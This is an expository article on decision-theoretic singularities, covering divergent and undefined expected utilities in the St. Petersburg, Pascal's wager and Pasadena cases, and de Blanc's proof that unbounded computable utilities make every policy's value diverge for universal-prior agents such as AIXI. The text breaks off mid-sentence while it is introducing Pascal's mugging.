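# Decision-theoretic singularities: infinite and undefined utilities in AI agents

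## How an expected utility can fail to be a number

Expected utility theory is the prevailing account of how an agent should choose when it does not know what its choice will lead to. The theory assigns each option a number, and the agent should choose the option with the highest one. This works for most everyday problems, but not for decision-theoretic singularities, which are problems where the number is infinite or does not exist, or where every option has a number but none is the highest.

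"Singularity" has its mathematical sense here. The function 1/x has a singularity at x = 0 because it is undefined there and has an ordinary value everywhere else. This sense is unrelated to the technological singularity, the imagined moment when machines improve themselves beyond human control. Few authors use the phrase "decision-theoretic singularity", so "divergent" and "undefined" are better search terms. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, writes of expected values that diverge, and reserves "singular point" for an endpoint at which an integral like that of 1/x diverges. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), a paper on idealised artificial agents, describes some expected utilities as undefined.

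### An ordinary choice

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, divides expected utility theory into three parts. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, higher for better. A probability function gives the chance of each outcome. The third part is a rule that values an option at the average of its possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. This average is the option's expected utility. An option described by its outcomes and their probabilities is called a prospect, lottery or gamble.

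The companion entry on expected utility itself, also under the title Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, has a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with an umbrella to lug around has utility 5, getting wet has utility 0, and staying dry with free hands has utility 10. The sums are short:

take the umbrella: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5

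leave the umbrella: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4

So the walker should take it. Now change the utilities to 4, 2 and 8. The order of the three outcomes is the same as before, but taking the umbrella is now worth 4 and leaving it is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, and the advice flips. The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, then, as well as the order. (Adding a constant to all the utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, changes nothing.)

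An agent that acts repeatedly needs a policy, a rule that gives its next action for every history of actions and observations. The best-known theoretical agent of this kind is AIXI, defined by Marcus Hutter. AIXI gives some weight to every computable environment, with more weight on simpler ones, and follows the policy with the highest expected utility. No computer could run it, but it is a useful idealisation. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, generalise AIXI so that it can assign a utility to each possible history of its interaction with the world. These histories correspond to "wet" and "dry" in the walker example, though there are far more of them.

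### Why the values must be finite and comparable

To pick the option with the highest expected utility, an agent must be able to compare the values of any two options. Real numbers can always be compared. Adding infinity as a single extra value allows only crude comparisons, because all infinitely valuable options tie. An option whose expected utility is undefined can't be ranked above, below or equal to any other.

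There is also a deeper reason, which lies in the axioms used to derive utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences over lotteries obey four axioms, some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the lotteries as the agent does. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. Transitivity rules out cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order. Continuity, the axiom that causes trouble here, requires that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, the agent finds some mixture of A and C exactly as good as B.

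An infinitely good outcome violates the continuity axiom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* gives an example in which A is a cheque for one dollar, B is a cheque for two dollars and C is a prize of infinite utility. A mixture of A and C is better than B if it includes any chance of C, however small, and worse than B if it includes none. So no probability of C makes the agent indifferent between the mixture and B.

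The theorem is also limited to lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. A forum post, *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes*, uses the axiom of choice to construct an agent that satisfies all four axioms but values an infinite lottery at a number unconnected with the utilities of its outcomes. Requiring a rational agent to maximise expected utility over infinitely many outcomes is therefore an extra assumption. It is a natural assumption, but most of the problems in this subject arise from it.

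A designer can keep expected utility finite by bounding the total utility an agent can receive. In the agent framework of *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), every history has a utility between 0 and 1, and the weights that discount later times add up to a finite total, so the value of the future can never exceed that total. This approach doesn't work for a designer who wants utility to grow without limit, for example with the number of lives saved or years lived.

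When a prospect has infinitely many outcomes, mathematicians calculate its expected gains and expected losses separately. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) states the usual rule that the expectation is the expected gains minus the expected losses, provided that at most one of the two is infinite. The expectation is +∞ if only the expected gains are infinite, −∞ if only the expected losses are, and undefined if both are. The St. Petersburg game is the classic case of infinite expected gains with no losses.

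### The St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game goes back to a letter of 9 September 1713 from Nicolaus Bernoulli to the mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort, in which the game used a die. Montmort replied that such problems held no difficulty, but he never did the calculation, which would have shown that the sum diverges. Gabriel Cramér replaced the die with a coin in 1728. In 1738, Bernoulli's cousin Daniel published the paper that gave the game its name, in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy.

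In the modern version a fair coin lands again and again until it first comes up heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ units. The chance of this is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected value is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which exceeds every finite number. Each further toss halves the chance and doubles the prize, so each one adds exactly 1, and there are infinitely many of them. Yet half of all players win 2 units, and three in four win no more than 4. The chance of winning more than a thousand units is 1 in 512. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an older version of its entry on the paradox, many commentators share Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even 25 dollars to play.

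If the prizes are in money, there is a good answer. Cramér pointed out that money matters less to people the more of it they have. If the utility of a sum is its square root, then the expected utility of his version, where the prizes start at 1 coin, is about 1.7. That is the utility of about 2.9 coins for certain, which is a reasonable price for the game. Daniel Bernoulli gave a similar answer using the logarithm. But the answer only works for those prizes. Karl Menger noted in 1934 that the prizes can be raised enough to make up for the diminishing value of money. For Cramér's player, paying 4ⁿ coins instead of 2ⁿ makes the expected utility infinite again, since the square root of 4ⁿ is 2ⁿ. Modern authors skip this step and state the prizes directly in units of utility. The remaining way to keep the sum finite is to assume a ceiling on utility itself, which is a much stronger claim than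 that the second million matters less than the first.

The St. Petersburg game has infinite expected utility even though none of its outcomes has infinite value. With probability 1, the coin eventually lands heads and the player receives a finite prize. Denying that anything has infinite value therefore doesn't avoid the problem. An odd consequence, which the philosopher James Joyce has pointed out, is that the game is better than any prize it could yield. By this reasoning, an agent that has just won a million units should give them back for another play, and should do the same after the next win, however large.

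Alan Hájek and Harris Nover argue that the infinity is not a bookkeeping mistake. Take a version of the game that stops, with no prize, if heads has not appeared by the tenth toss. Its expected value is 10. The version that stops after forty tosses is worth 40. The full game pays at least as much as each of these on every sequence of tosses. By dominance (the principle that an option at least as good in every case is at least as good overall), it must therefore be worth at least 10, at least 40, and at least as much as any other finite number. Anyone who wants to give the game a finite value has to say where this argument fails. The game still seems to be worth so little because even the forty-toss version, with a top prize of over a trillion units, is worth only 40.

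An agent could perhaps accept paying a high price to play, but ties between games are a more serious problem. In the Petrograd game, which Mark Colyvan introduced in 2008, the player wins one unit more than in the St. Petersburg game on every possible sequence of tosses. The Petrograd game is plainly better, but its expected utility is also infinite, so the theory ranks the two games as equal. For the same reason, it ranks the St. Petersburg game as equal to a version with all the prizes doubled, and to a version played with a coin that has only a 0.4 chance of heads, which tends to give longer runs and bigger prizes (the terms of the sum are 0.8, 0.96, 1.152 and rising).

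Dominance can settle some of these comparisons without expected utility, but not many. If the Petrograd game's prize for a first head on toss 100 is lowered to one unit less than the St. Petersburg game pays, neither game dominates the other. The altered game still pays more on every other sequence, and the chance of a first head on toss 100 is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

### Pascal's wager

In the St. Petersburg game the infinity builds up from finite pieces. Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God, published in 1670, puts it in by hand. Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, lays out the decision as a table with two acts and two states of the world:

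| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₂ |
| Wager against God | f₁ | f₃ |

The three f's are finite numbers, and it makes no difference which. If p is the agent's probability that God exists, and p is above zero, then wagering for God is worth

∞ × p + f₂ × (1 − p) = ∞

and wagering against is worth some finite amount. Pascal concludes that a rational person must wager for God. The appeal of the argument is that p drops out. A convinced believer and someone who gives God one chance in a billion get the same answer.

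Most critics object to the premises, arguing for example that there are many possible gods or that a good God would not reward belief adopted for personal gain. Hájek grants all the premises and argues that the conclusion still does not follow. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin, wagers for God if it lands heads, and wagers against God otherwise. The expected utility of this plan is half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinite, so the plan is exactly as good as wagering for God outright. The same is true of other mixed strategies, as game theorists call such plans, such as wagering for God only if a die lands on 6 or only if the agent's lottery ticket wins next week. Richard Jeffrey and Antony Duff made this observation in the 1980s, and Hájek develops it.

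Hájek then argues that whatever someone decides to do, there is some chance that they will end up wagering for God anyway. A person who goes out for a beer to avoid thinking about the question may come home converted. Even a devil-worshipper should allow some probability of wagering for God. If so, every act is already a mixed strategy with infinite expected utility. Hájek concludes that "all practical reasoning turns out to be useless." The wager was strong because the size of the probability does not matter, but for the same reason it now supports every act equally. A program that searched these options for the highest value would return whichever one it checked first.

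An obvious repair, proposed by George Schlesinger, is to choose, among the acts with infinite value, the one that gives the best chance of the infinite prize. This rules out the coin and the die. Hájek finds the proposal plausible on its face, but his objection still holds, because this is an additional rule that does not follow from maximising expected utility. *Taking Stock of Infinite Value* responds to the objection by rebuilding the wager on a theory that compares utilities by ratios, and so can distinguish a half chance of salvation from certain salvation.

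Some critics think the table should include a second infinity. If wagering against a God who exists brings infinite misery, that outcome has a value of −∞. By Hájek's reasoning, an act with some chance of leading to either wager then has both infinite gains and infinite losses, so its expected utility is undefined. Schlesinger's rule does not apply as it stands, because the agent must now consider both the probability of infinite gain and the probability of infinite loss, with no way to weigh one against the other.

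### The Pasadena game

One can get the same result without any infinite outcome. Nover and Hájek (2004), in *Vexing Expectations*, keep the coin from the St. Petersburg game and change the prizes. If the first head comes on toss n and n is odd, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units. If n is even, the player has to pay 2ⁿ/n units. The payoffs run +2, −2, +8/3, −4, +32/5 and so on, growing without limit in both directions. Multiplying each by its probability gives

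1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + ⅕ − …

This is the alternating harmonic series. In this order, its terms add up to the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, which looks like a reasonable price for the game.

The trouble is the phrase "in this order". Take the same terms, but let two negative ones follow each positive one:

1 − ½ − ¼ + ⅓ − ⅙ − ⅛ + ⅕ − …

Every term of the first series appears here exactly once. Combining each positive term with the negative term just after it (1 − ½ = ½, ⅓ − ⅙ = ⅙, and so on) gives ½ − ¼ + ⅙ − ⅛ + …, which is the first series with every term halved. The total is therefore half the logarithm of 2, about 0.35.

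Reordering the terms can give any total, not just a half. The positive terms add up to infinity, and so do the sizes of the negative ones. To reach 345, for example, we add positive terms until the total passes 345, then negative terms until it drops below, and keep alternating. We can always cross 345 again because both sums are infinite, and the total converges to 345 because the terms shrink towards zero. Bernhard Riemann proved that this works for any target, and that other orders send the total to +∞ or −∞. By the rule about gains and losses, the expectation is undefined.

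Nover and Hájek argue that the order of the tosses does not settle the order in which to add the terms. Suppose someone writes the payoff for each possible outcome on its own card, drops the cards, and stacks them in a different order. The game has not changed, since the payoff on each card is still correct for the toss on which the first head comes. If the game's value depended on the order of the sum, shuffling the cards would change that value. The argument seems persuasive within its limits. It shows that expected utility theory itself gives no reason to prefer one order, but a further principle might, and Kenny Easwaran has proposed one that supports the logarithm of 2 as the game's value.

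The practical problem is again a failed comparison. The Altadena game is the Pasadena game with every payoff raised by one unit, so it is better however the coin lands. But expected utility theory doesn't rank it above the Pasadena game, because neither game has an expected utility.

The problem can also arise without a series whose terms can be reordered. Wilkinson (2026), in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, describes the Agnesi game, in which the payoff v can be any real number and has probability density 1/(π(1 + v²)), known as the Cauchy distribution. Its expectation is undefined because the gains alone have infinite expectation and so do the losses, even though the density is symmetric about 0. Averaging from −R to R and letting R grow gives 0, while averaging from −R to 2R, which also covers the whole line in the limit, gives (ln 2)/π, or about 0.22. The result therefore depends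 on how the endpoints are chosen, just as it depends on the order of the cards in the Pasadena game.

### How one bad prospect spoils the rest

Nobody will ever offer a real St. Petersburg game. Jeffrey said that anyone who did so "is a liar, for he is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank." An agent might reasonably believe this and still be in trouble, because it has to be certain. Suppose that it gives the offer one chance in a million of being honest. That chance is worth

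one millionth + one millionth + one millionth + …

and this is infinite as well. It just takes a million terms to get as far as the full game gets in one. Hájek and Michael Smithson call the paradox contagious for this reason.

The problem also spreads to decisions that have nothing to do with coins. In the earlier umbrella example, taking the umbrella was worth 5 and leaving it was worth 4. If there is also a one-in-a-million chance that a stranger on the road will offer the walker a genuine St. Petersburg game, whichever act the walker chooses, then both acts have infinite expected utility. The theory no longer ranks taking the umbrella above leaving it.

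When two acts both have infinite expected utility, an agent cannot cancel what they have in common by subtracting one value from the other. Two copies of the St. Petersburg game that use the same coin tosses pay the same on every sequence, so the difference between them is always 0. The Petrograd game, played on the same tosses, always pays 1 more than the St. Petersburg game, so the difference is always 1. All of these games have infinite expected utility, so ∞ − ∞ would have to equal both 0 and 1, and mathematicians therefore leave it undefined. The individual outcomes distinguish the two cases, but the agent loses that information when it adds them up.

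Going back to the individual outcomes helps with the umbrella, but it does not always help. Martin Peterson describes two games in which the player can win a free play of the St. Petersburg game as a bonus. The first game gives the bonus if the first head comes on the second toss, and the second game gives it if the first head comes on the third. The first game is clearly better, since it offers the bonus with probability ¼ instead of ⅛. But when the agent compares the games toss by toss, the difference is +∞ at the second toss and −∞ at the third, which gives ∞ − ∞ again.

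Wilkinson explains that any prospect with a positive probability of the Pasadena game has no expected utility, however small that probability is and whatever else the prospect contains. Expected value therefore cannot compare a sure gain of a thousand units with the same gain plus a one-in-a-billion chance of Pasadena, whereas it would rank the two as equal if both were infinite. It does not even rank the second prospect as equally good as itself.

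Wilkinson argues that this problem affects every moral choice for people who hold that lives matter equally whenever they occur, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in those lives, and that the best option is the one with the highest expected sum. His first argument starts from the possibility that a Pasadena game will someday be played with lives or happiness as the stakes. It seems overconfident to give this probability zero. If the probability is above zero, the value of the future is undefined, and so is the value of every act.

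He does not think this argument is decisive, for two reasons. Perhaps people know that physical law forbids any such game and may therefore give it zero probability. Or perhaps open-mindedness only requires giving some probability to every possible outcome, not to every possible distribution of outcomes. The second reason looks stronger, because an agent can allow that the future might be worth any amount, however large, and still have a finite expectation if the probabilities shrink fast enough as the amounts grow.

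Wilkinson's second argument is meant to get round this with a model of the far future, which he acknowledges is speculative. Civilisation spreads to places so far apart that a disaster in one cannot reach the others. Each settlement has some chance of dying out and at least as large a chance of founding another, and an average year of life in one is equally likely to be good or bad. Under these assumptions, very large totals, good and bad, are unlikely, but their probabilities are not low enough to keep the expectations finite, so both the gains and the losses have infinite expectation. By the same contagion, a small positive probability that the model is right would be enough for it to matter. Wilkinson grants that endless growth may well be physically impossible, but he thinks that people most plausibly do not know this, and that their ignorance could be enough to keep the probability above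 zero. He concludes that expected value theory needs a stronger extension, and he thinks that one is available.

### The kinds of failure

Infinite or undefined values can also arise without a gamble. An agent that receives one unit of utility at every step forever gets a total of 1 + 1 + 1 + …, and one that receives two units gets 2 + 2 + 2 + …. Ord notes that on the standard theory of sums, both totals equal +∞, even though the second agent does better at every step.

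In other cases, every option has a finite value, but no option is best. For example, if an agent can name any whole number and receive that many units of utility, it could always do better by naming a larger one.

The last kind comes from the probabilities. In one version of the theory, evidential decision theory, the agent weighs each outcome by its probability given the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines that probability as the probability of the act and the outcome together, divided by the probability of the act. If the agent is certain it will not perform the act, that probability is zero divided by zero.

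| Kind of failure | Example | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite outcome | Pascal's wager | Any positive chance of the outcome has the same infinite value |
| Infinite expectation | St. Petersburg game | Every payoff is finite, but the probability-weighted sum is infinite |
| Order-dependent expectation | Pasadena game | Gains and losses are both infinite, and the total depends on the order of the terms |
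| Endless sum | One unit per step for ever, against two | Both totals are infinite, so the better stream does not rank higher |
| No maximum | Naming any whole number as one's prize | Every option is finite, and another option beats it |
| Division by zero | An act that the agent is certain not to perform | The probabilities of its outcomes are 0/0 |

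## Why a universal prior makes every policy's value diverge

The St. Petersburg game disrupts an agent's decisions only if the agent assigns a positive probability to encountering it. Some theoretical agents must do so, because they assign a positive probability to every environment that a computer program could produce. Peter de Blanc proved in two papers that such an agent cannot have finite expected utilities if its utility function is computable and unbounded.

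### The agent and its prior

In each cycle, the agent in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, the later of the two papers, outputs an action and the environment returns a perception. The environment is a function that gives the next perception for every string of actions so far. The agent doesn't know which function it faces, so it starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the candidates, and drops those that contradict what it has seen. Its utility function assigns a number to every infinite stream of perceptions. A policy and an environment together determine the whole stream, so the agent can value a policy by averaging the stream's utility over the remaining environments.

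De Blanc assumes that every computable environment has a probability above zero, and that these probabilities have a computable lower bound. This means some program can read any environment program and return a positive number no greater than that environment's probability. The prior itself need not be computable.

Hutter's AIXI is an agent of this type, with a universal prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) defines a universal prior as any rule that gives each environment in a very broad class a positive weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. The usual weight is 1/2ᴷ, where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Averaging all the environments with these weights produces a single environment, the universal mixture. AIXI is a policy that maximizes expected discounted reward in that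 mixture.

De Blanc's environments are deterministic, but this leaves out nothing important because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones, as *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out. AIXI's prior also has the lower bound he needs. No program can compute K, but any program for an environment is at least as long as the shortest one, so its length gives an upper bound on K and therefore a lower bound on 1/2ᴷ. The choice of programming language doesn't matter, because changing it shifts K by at most a constant.

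*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper limit of a formal measure of machine intelligence, the reward an agent can expect across all computable tasks. Like AIXI, this measure is uncomputable. De Blanc's result concerns whether the quantity such an agent should maximise exists, which is a more basic question than whether it can be computed.

### The theorem

The theorem requires a utility function that is "computably unbounded from above". This means that a program can read a finite opening of a perception stream and, for some openings, compute a lower bound on the utility of every stream that begins that way. These lower bounds must have no upper limit, and the program may run forever on some openings. Suppose the agent sees a whole number on a screen in every cycle, and its utility is the number in cycle 1,000. The program can read the utility from any opening that includes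 that cycle, and the number can be arbitrarily large.

If the utility function is computably unbounded from above on the streams that are still possible, every policy's expected utility is +∞ or undefined. If it is computably unbounded from below, every policy's expected utility is −∞ or undefined. If it is both, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

The condition "still possible" matters because once cycle 1,000 has passed, the agent with the screen knows its utility and the theorem no longer applies to it. Until then, expected utility can't help the agent choose a policy. Its utilities can't fall below zero, so no infinite losses offset the infinite gains, and every policy has an expected utility of +∞, including covering the screen and doing nothing for 999 cycles.

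### How the proof works

The proof builds a family of environments whose utilities rise faster than their probabilities fall. Given a target m, de Blanc first searches for an opening with a certified utility of at least m. He runs the certifying program on every opening for every number of steps, in an order that eventually reaches each combination, because if he tested the openings one after another, the program might run forever on the first. With this ordering, the search succeeds for every m.

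Now take any program that prints a whole number N and stops. De Blanc wraps it in an environment that works as follows:

1. It repeats the perceptions that the agent has already received.
2. It runs the program inside it to obtain N.
3. It searches for a continuation that certifies a utility of at least N.
4. It shows the agent that continuation, and then one arbitrary symbol for ever.

This environment does not depend on the agent's actions, so it yields the same utility under every policy, and the theorem therefore covers all policies.

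The next step is to find programs that print very large numbers for their length. Put all programs in a numbered list, and let B(n) be the largest number printed by any of the first n programs, ignoring those that never stop. De Blanc shows that B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. Suppose B exceeded some computable function f only finitely many times. Then for a large enough constant c, f(n) + c would be greater than B(n) for every n. But by Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, some program computes its own position m in the list and prints f(m) + c. It is one of the first m programs, so B(m) is at least f(m) + c, which is a contradiction.

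The prior's floor provides the function for B to beat. For each n, take the environments built from the first n programs, compute the floor on each one's probability, and let R(n) be 1 divided by the lowest floor, rounded up. R is computable, so B(n) is at least R(n) for infinitely many n. Each time this happens, the environment built from the program that printed B(n) has a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/R(n). Its term in the expected utility is therefore at least

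B(n) × 1/R(n) ≥ 1

B grows without limit, so this happens for infinitely many environments. A sum with infinitely many terms of 1 or more cannot converge.

The argument depends mostly on the floor being computable. The floor must return a value for every program text without waiting to see whether the program ever stops, and B grows so fast because there is no general way to know which programs will stop.

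### Short programs and huge numbers

B is related to the Busy Beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. Radó's function gives the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine (a very simple idealised computer) with n internal states can take before it halts, starting from a blank tape. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proved that the value for five states is 47,176,870, the first new value in over 40 years. Nobody knows the value for six states, but *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits* (Tromp, 2026) reports that it is larger than a tower of 2s, each the exponent of the one below, where the number of 2s is itself too large to write out in digits.

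To compare payoffs with probabilities, it is easier to measure programs in bits. BusyBeaverWiki's *Lambda Calculus* lists the longest output of any program of each length in a minimal programming language. Suppose that an agent gets one unit of utility for each bit of output, and gives a program of n bits the weight 1/2ⁿ:

| Program length (bits) | Longest output (bits) | Output × weight |
|---|---|---|
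| 20 | 20 | 0.00002 |
| 30 | 160 | 0.00000015 |
| 34 | 327,686 | 0.00002 |
| 35 | 3.8 × 10¹³ | 1,100 |
| 36 | 5.8 × 10⁷⁷ | 8 × 10⁶⁶ |
| 38 | over 10¹⁹⁷²⁹ | over 10¹⁹⁷¹⁷ |

Up to 34 bits, the penalty for program length far outweighs the growth in output, so an agent that considered only programs this short would see no sign of divergence. The 35th bit halves the weight but makes the output more than a hundred million times longer. Tromp proves that at 49 bits there is a program whose output exceeds Graham's number, a number from combinatorics too large to write out even as a tower of exponents.

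A real member of de Blanc's family would be longer than these programs, since it also has to replay the past and run the search. If the extra code took a trillion bits, we would have to divide every figure in the last column by 2 to the power of a trillion, which is roughly a 1 followed by 300 billion zeros. But the number of bits in the longest output of a 39-bit program is greater than a 1 followed by a trillion zeros, so the payoff is still far larger than the divisor.

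With AIXI's prior, the terms can grow without limit even without a function that grows as fast as B. Specifying a whole number m takes only slightly more than log₂ m bits, so an environment whose only adjustable part is m has a weight of very roughly 1/m. If that environment yields a utility of m², its term in the expected utility sum is roughly m, which grows without limit as m increases. De Blanc needs B because his theorem also covers priors that fall far more steeply than 1/2ᴷ, as long as they have a positive computable lower bound.

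### Why evidence does not help

A long and uneventful history does not let an agent dismiss the strange environments consistent with it. Evidence eliminates some environments, but it never lowers the probability of a deterministic one that fits. Such an environment predicted the observations with certainty, so by Bayes' rule its new probability is its old one divided by the prior probability of the observations, which is at most 1. If the observations eliminate environments with nine tenths of the prior probability, each deterministic survivor becomes at least ten times as probable.

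The agent's observations never rule out de Blanc's environments, because these environments replay the agent's history before they do anything unusual. An agent that has seen a million ordinary mornings still gives some probability to a world that is ordinary up to this morning and then produces a perception of enormous utility. A longer history may take more bits to replay, but the history at any given time is finite, so replaying it reduces the weights of the whole family by a fixed factor, and the payoffs outgrow any fixed factor. Like the victim in Pascal's mugging, the agent faces a tiny chance of a vast payoff, even if nobody makes it an offer.

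### The one-shot version

The earlier paper, de Blanc (2007), *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, uses a simpler model in which the environment is a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent picks an input and gets a utility that depends on the output. It has already tried finitely many inputs, and it gives every computable function that agrees with those trials a positive probability, again with a computable lower bound.

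Under these assumptions, if the utility function is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of every untried input diverges. If the utility function is bounded, every expected utility converges. A computable, unbounded function leads to divergence however slowly it grows, even if utility is the logarithm of the output or the logarithm of that logarithm, because some programs print numbers large enough to offset the slow growth.

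The agent in this model can at least value the inputs it has tried, since trying them again gives the same outputs. The agent in the 2009 model can't do this, because its next perception can depend on the entire string of its actions, which it never gets to repeat.

### Caring about the world instead of perceptions

The 2009 paper lists four ways to avoid this result, each of which gives up one of the assumptions. De Blanc thinks the most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on perceptions. He compares it to assuming that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends rather than the people themselves. If utility depends on what the world contains, the theorem as stated doesn't apply.

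The divergence can still return. A draft note, *The trouble with unbounded utility functions (work in progress)*, considers an agent that values a universe in proportion to the number of happy lives in it, even if the lives are identical. For each number m, it describes a universe whose program contains all of the agent's past observations as fixed data and then simulates one long happy life f(m) times, where f is an extremely fast-growing computable function. These programs differ only in m, so each universe's weight is a constant divided by m. Its utility is proportional to f(m), and the sum of f(m)/m over all m diverges.

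This argument has its own weak points, some of them acknowledged in the draft. It treats the universe as a program with a "real" part and a hidden workspace, which is odd metaphysics. It also assumes that the value of identical lives adds up. To avoid this assumption, the draft proposes a program that searches for universes with provably high utility and then runs one. But the search would have to establish each universe's utility without simulating it, since the simulations could contain suffering. Even so, moving utility from perceptions to the world doesn't seem to help much by itself. An agent that wants as many happy lives as possible, with no limit, is the sort of agent people have in mind when they ask for an unbounded utility function, and the draft's construction applies to it directly.

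### Utilities that no program can compute

De Blanc next suggests an uncomputable utility function, such as the Kolmogorov complexity of the agent's perception stream. This utility has no upper limit, but it isn't computably unbounded. Suppose a program could certify, for any m, an opening whose continuations all have complexity above m. Then "find the first opening certified above m and add zeros forever" would describe one of those continuations in about log₂ m bits plus a constant, which is less than m when m is large. So no such program exists, and the theorem doesn't apply.

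De Blanc states that the expected utility of any policy is then finite. This is true for computable policies under his sample prior from earlier in the paper, which gives the environment at position i in a list of programs a weight proportional to 1/2ⁱ. The stream from that environment has a complexity of only slightly more than log₂ i, plus a constant, and the weights fall much faster than the logarithm rises.

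The expected utility does not converge under the standard universal prior. Tadaki (2008) proved in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* that the sum of K(s)/2ᴷ⁽ˢ⁾ over all finite strings s is infinite. For each string s, there is an environment that shows the agent s, marks where it ends, and then shows zeros forever. This environment and the stream it produces both have the same complexity as s, up to an additive constant. The expected utility therefore contains Tadaki's sum, up to constant factors and a finite correction, and is infinite for every policy.

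Tadaki's theorem also shows that the sum is still infinite when the weights 1/2ᴷ are multiplied by the logarithm of K instead of K, or by many other computable functions that grow very slowly. This is because the weights are, up to a constant factor, at least as large as any others that have a finite total and that a program can approximate from below. If multiplying them by a growing computable function left the total finite, the new weights would eventually exceed the old ones by any factor, which is impossible. An agent with AIXI's prior could have finite expectations if its utility rose with complexity more slowly than every computable unbounded function. But nobody could write such a function as a program, and it is hard to think of a goal it would represent.

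### Fewer hypotheses

The agent could also consider fewer environments. If there are only finitely many, and each gives a finite utility, the sum is finite. But *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) notes that Bayesian agents such as AIXI typically work well only if the true environment is among their hypotheses. A universal prior was appealing because the designer didn't need to know in advance what the world would be like.

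The class of environments would also have to exclude very simple worlds, such as ones where a screen shows a number that the agent has no reason to think impossible. Removing only the environments that run Busy Beaver programs isn't enough for AIXI's prior, because environments that just specify a number m and yield m² already make the sum diverge.

A designer could instead keep all the environments and lower the probabilities of those with high utilities. If each weight shrinks in proportion to the utility available, the sum can converge. By de Blanc's theorem, such a prior cannot have a computable floor. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) mentions a different condition, under which the total reward of any policy tends to zero further down the list of environments. Since a sequence of finite numbers that tends to zero is bounded, this condition bounds the total reward each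 policy can earn.

### How AIXI keeps its values finite

The remaining way to avoid divergence is to bound the utility function, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest option. Ordinary AIXI already has such a bound. Leike and Hutter assume rewards between 0 and 1 and discount weights with a finite total. An earlier version of AIXI, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, instead gives the agent a finite lifetime and adds up the rewards over that lifetime.

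Without the limit on rewards, discounting would not make the sum converge. If rewards could be any size, each of de Blanc's environments could give its entire enormous reward in the next cycle. The discount would then multiply all these rewards by the same constant, so the sum would still diverge.

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's rewards with a utility for each whole history, but two of their assumptions keep these utilities bounded. They allow only finitely many actions and percepts, and they require the utility function to be continuous, so that a long enough opening of an infinite history determines its utility as closely as desired. If the utilities had no upper bound, at least one of the finitely many possible first steps would have continuations with arbitrarily high utilities. The same would be true of some second step after it, and so on. Together, these steps would form an infinite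 history. Every opening of that history would still have continuations with arbitrarily high utilities, so no opening would narrow down the history's utility, which contradicts continuity. The argument doesn't apply to de Blanc's agent with the numbered screen, because there are infinitely many numbers it might see.

Even when all values are finite, a universal prior can give every policy the same value. Leike and Hutter construct such a prior for any finite lifetime of m steps. With two possible actions, they change the machine that runs the environment programs so that every program must start with m extra bits, each of which either swaps the agent's action at the corresponding step or leaves it unchanged. Every pattern of swaps has the same weight, so on average the agent's actions make no difference to what it perceives during its lifetime. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural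 because even its shortest program is longer than m bits. But it satisfies the definition of a universal machine, and AIXI's behaviour under it depends entirely on how the agent breaks ties.

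## Tiny chances of vast payoffs: Pascal's mugging and how language models respond

An agent with limited memory considers only finitely many hypotheses, so it can avoid the divergence in de Blanc's theorem. It can still make terrible choices, because a hypothesis with a tiny probability can have a payoff large enough to outweigh all the other hypotheses in the agent's expected utility calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, named this problem Pascal's mugging.

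### The mugger's offer

In Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, or 7,625,597,484,987. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 3s, each the exponent of the one below, more than 7 trillion levels high. The mugger's number has four arrows, but it is finite and a very short program can compute it, so mentioning it makes a hypothesis only slightly more complex.

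Yudkowsky's follow-up post, *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), has a friendlier mugger and a smaller number. For five dollars he offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10^(10¹⁰⁰), or a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Suppose the agent values each life at one unit and can describe the mugger's story in 60 bits. The story's prior weight is 1/2⁶⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁸, so paying is worth roughly

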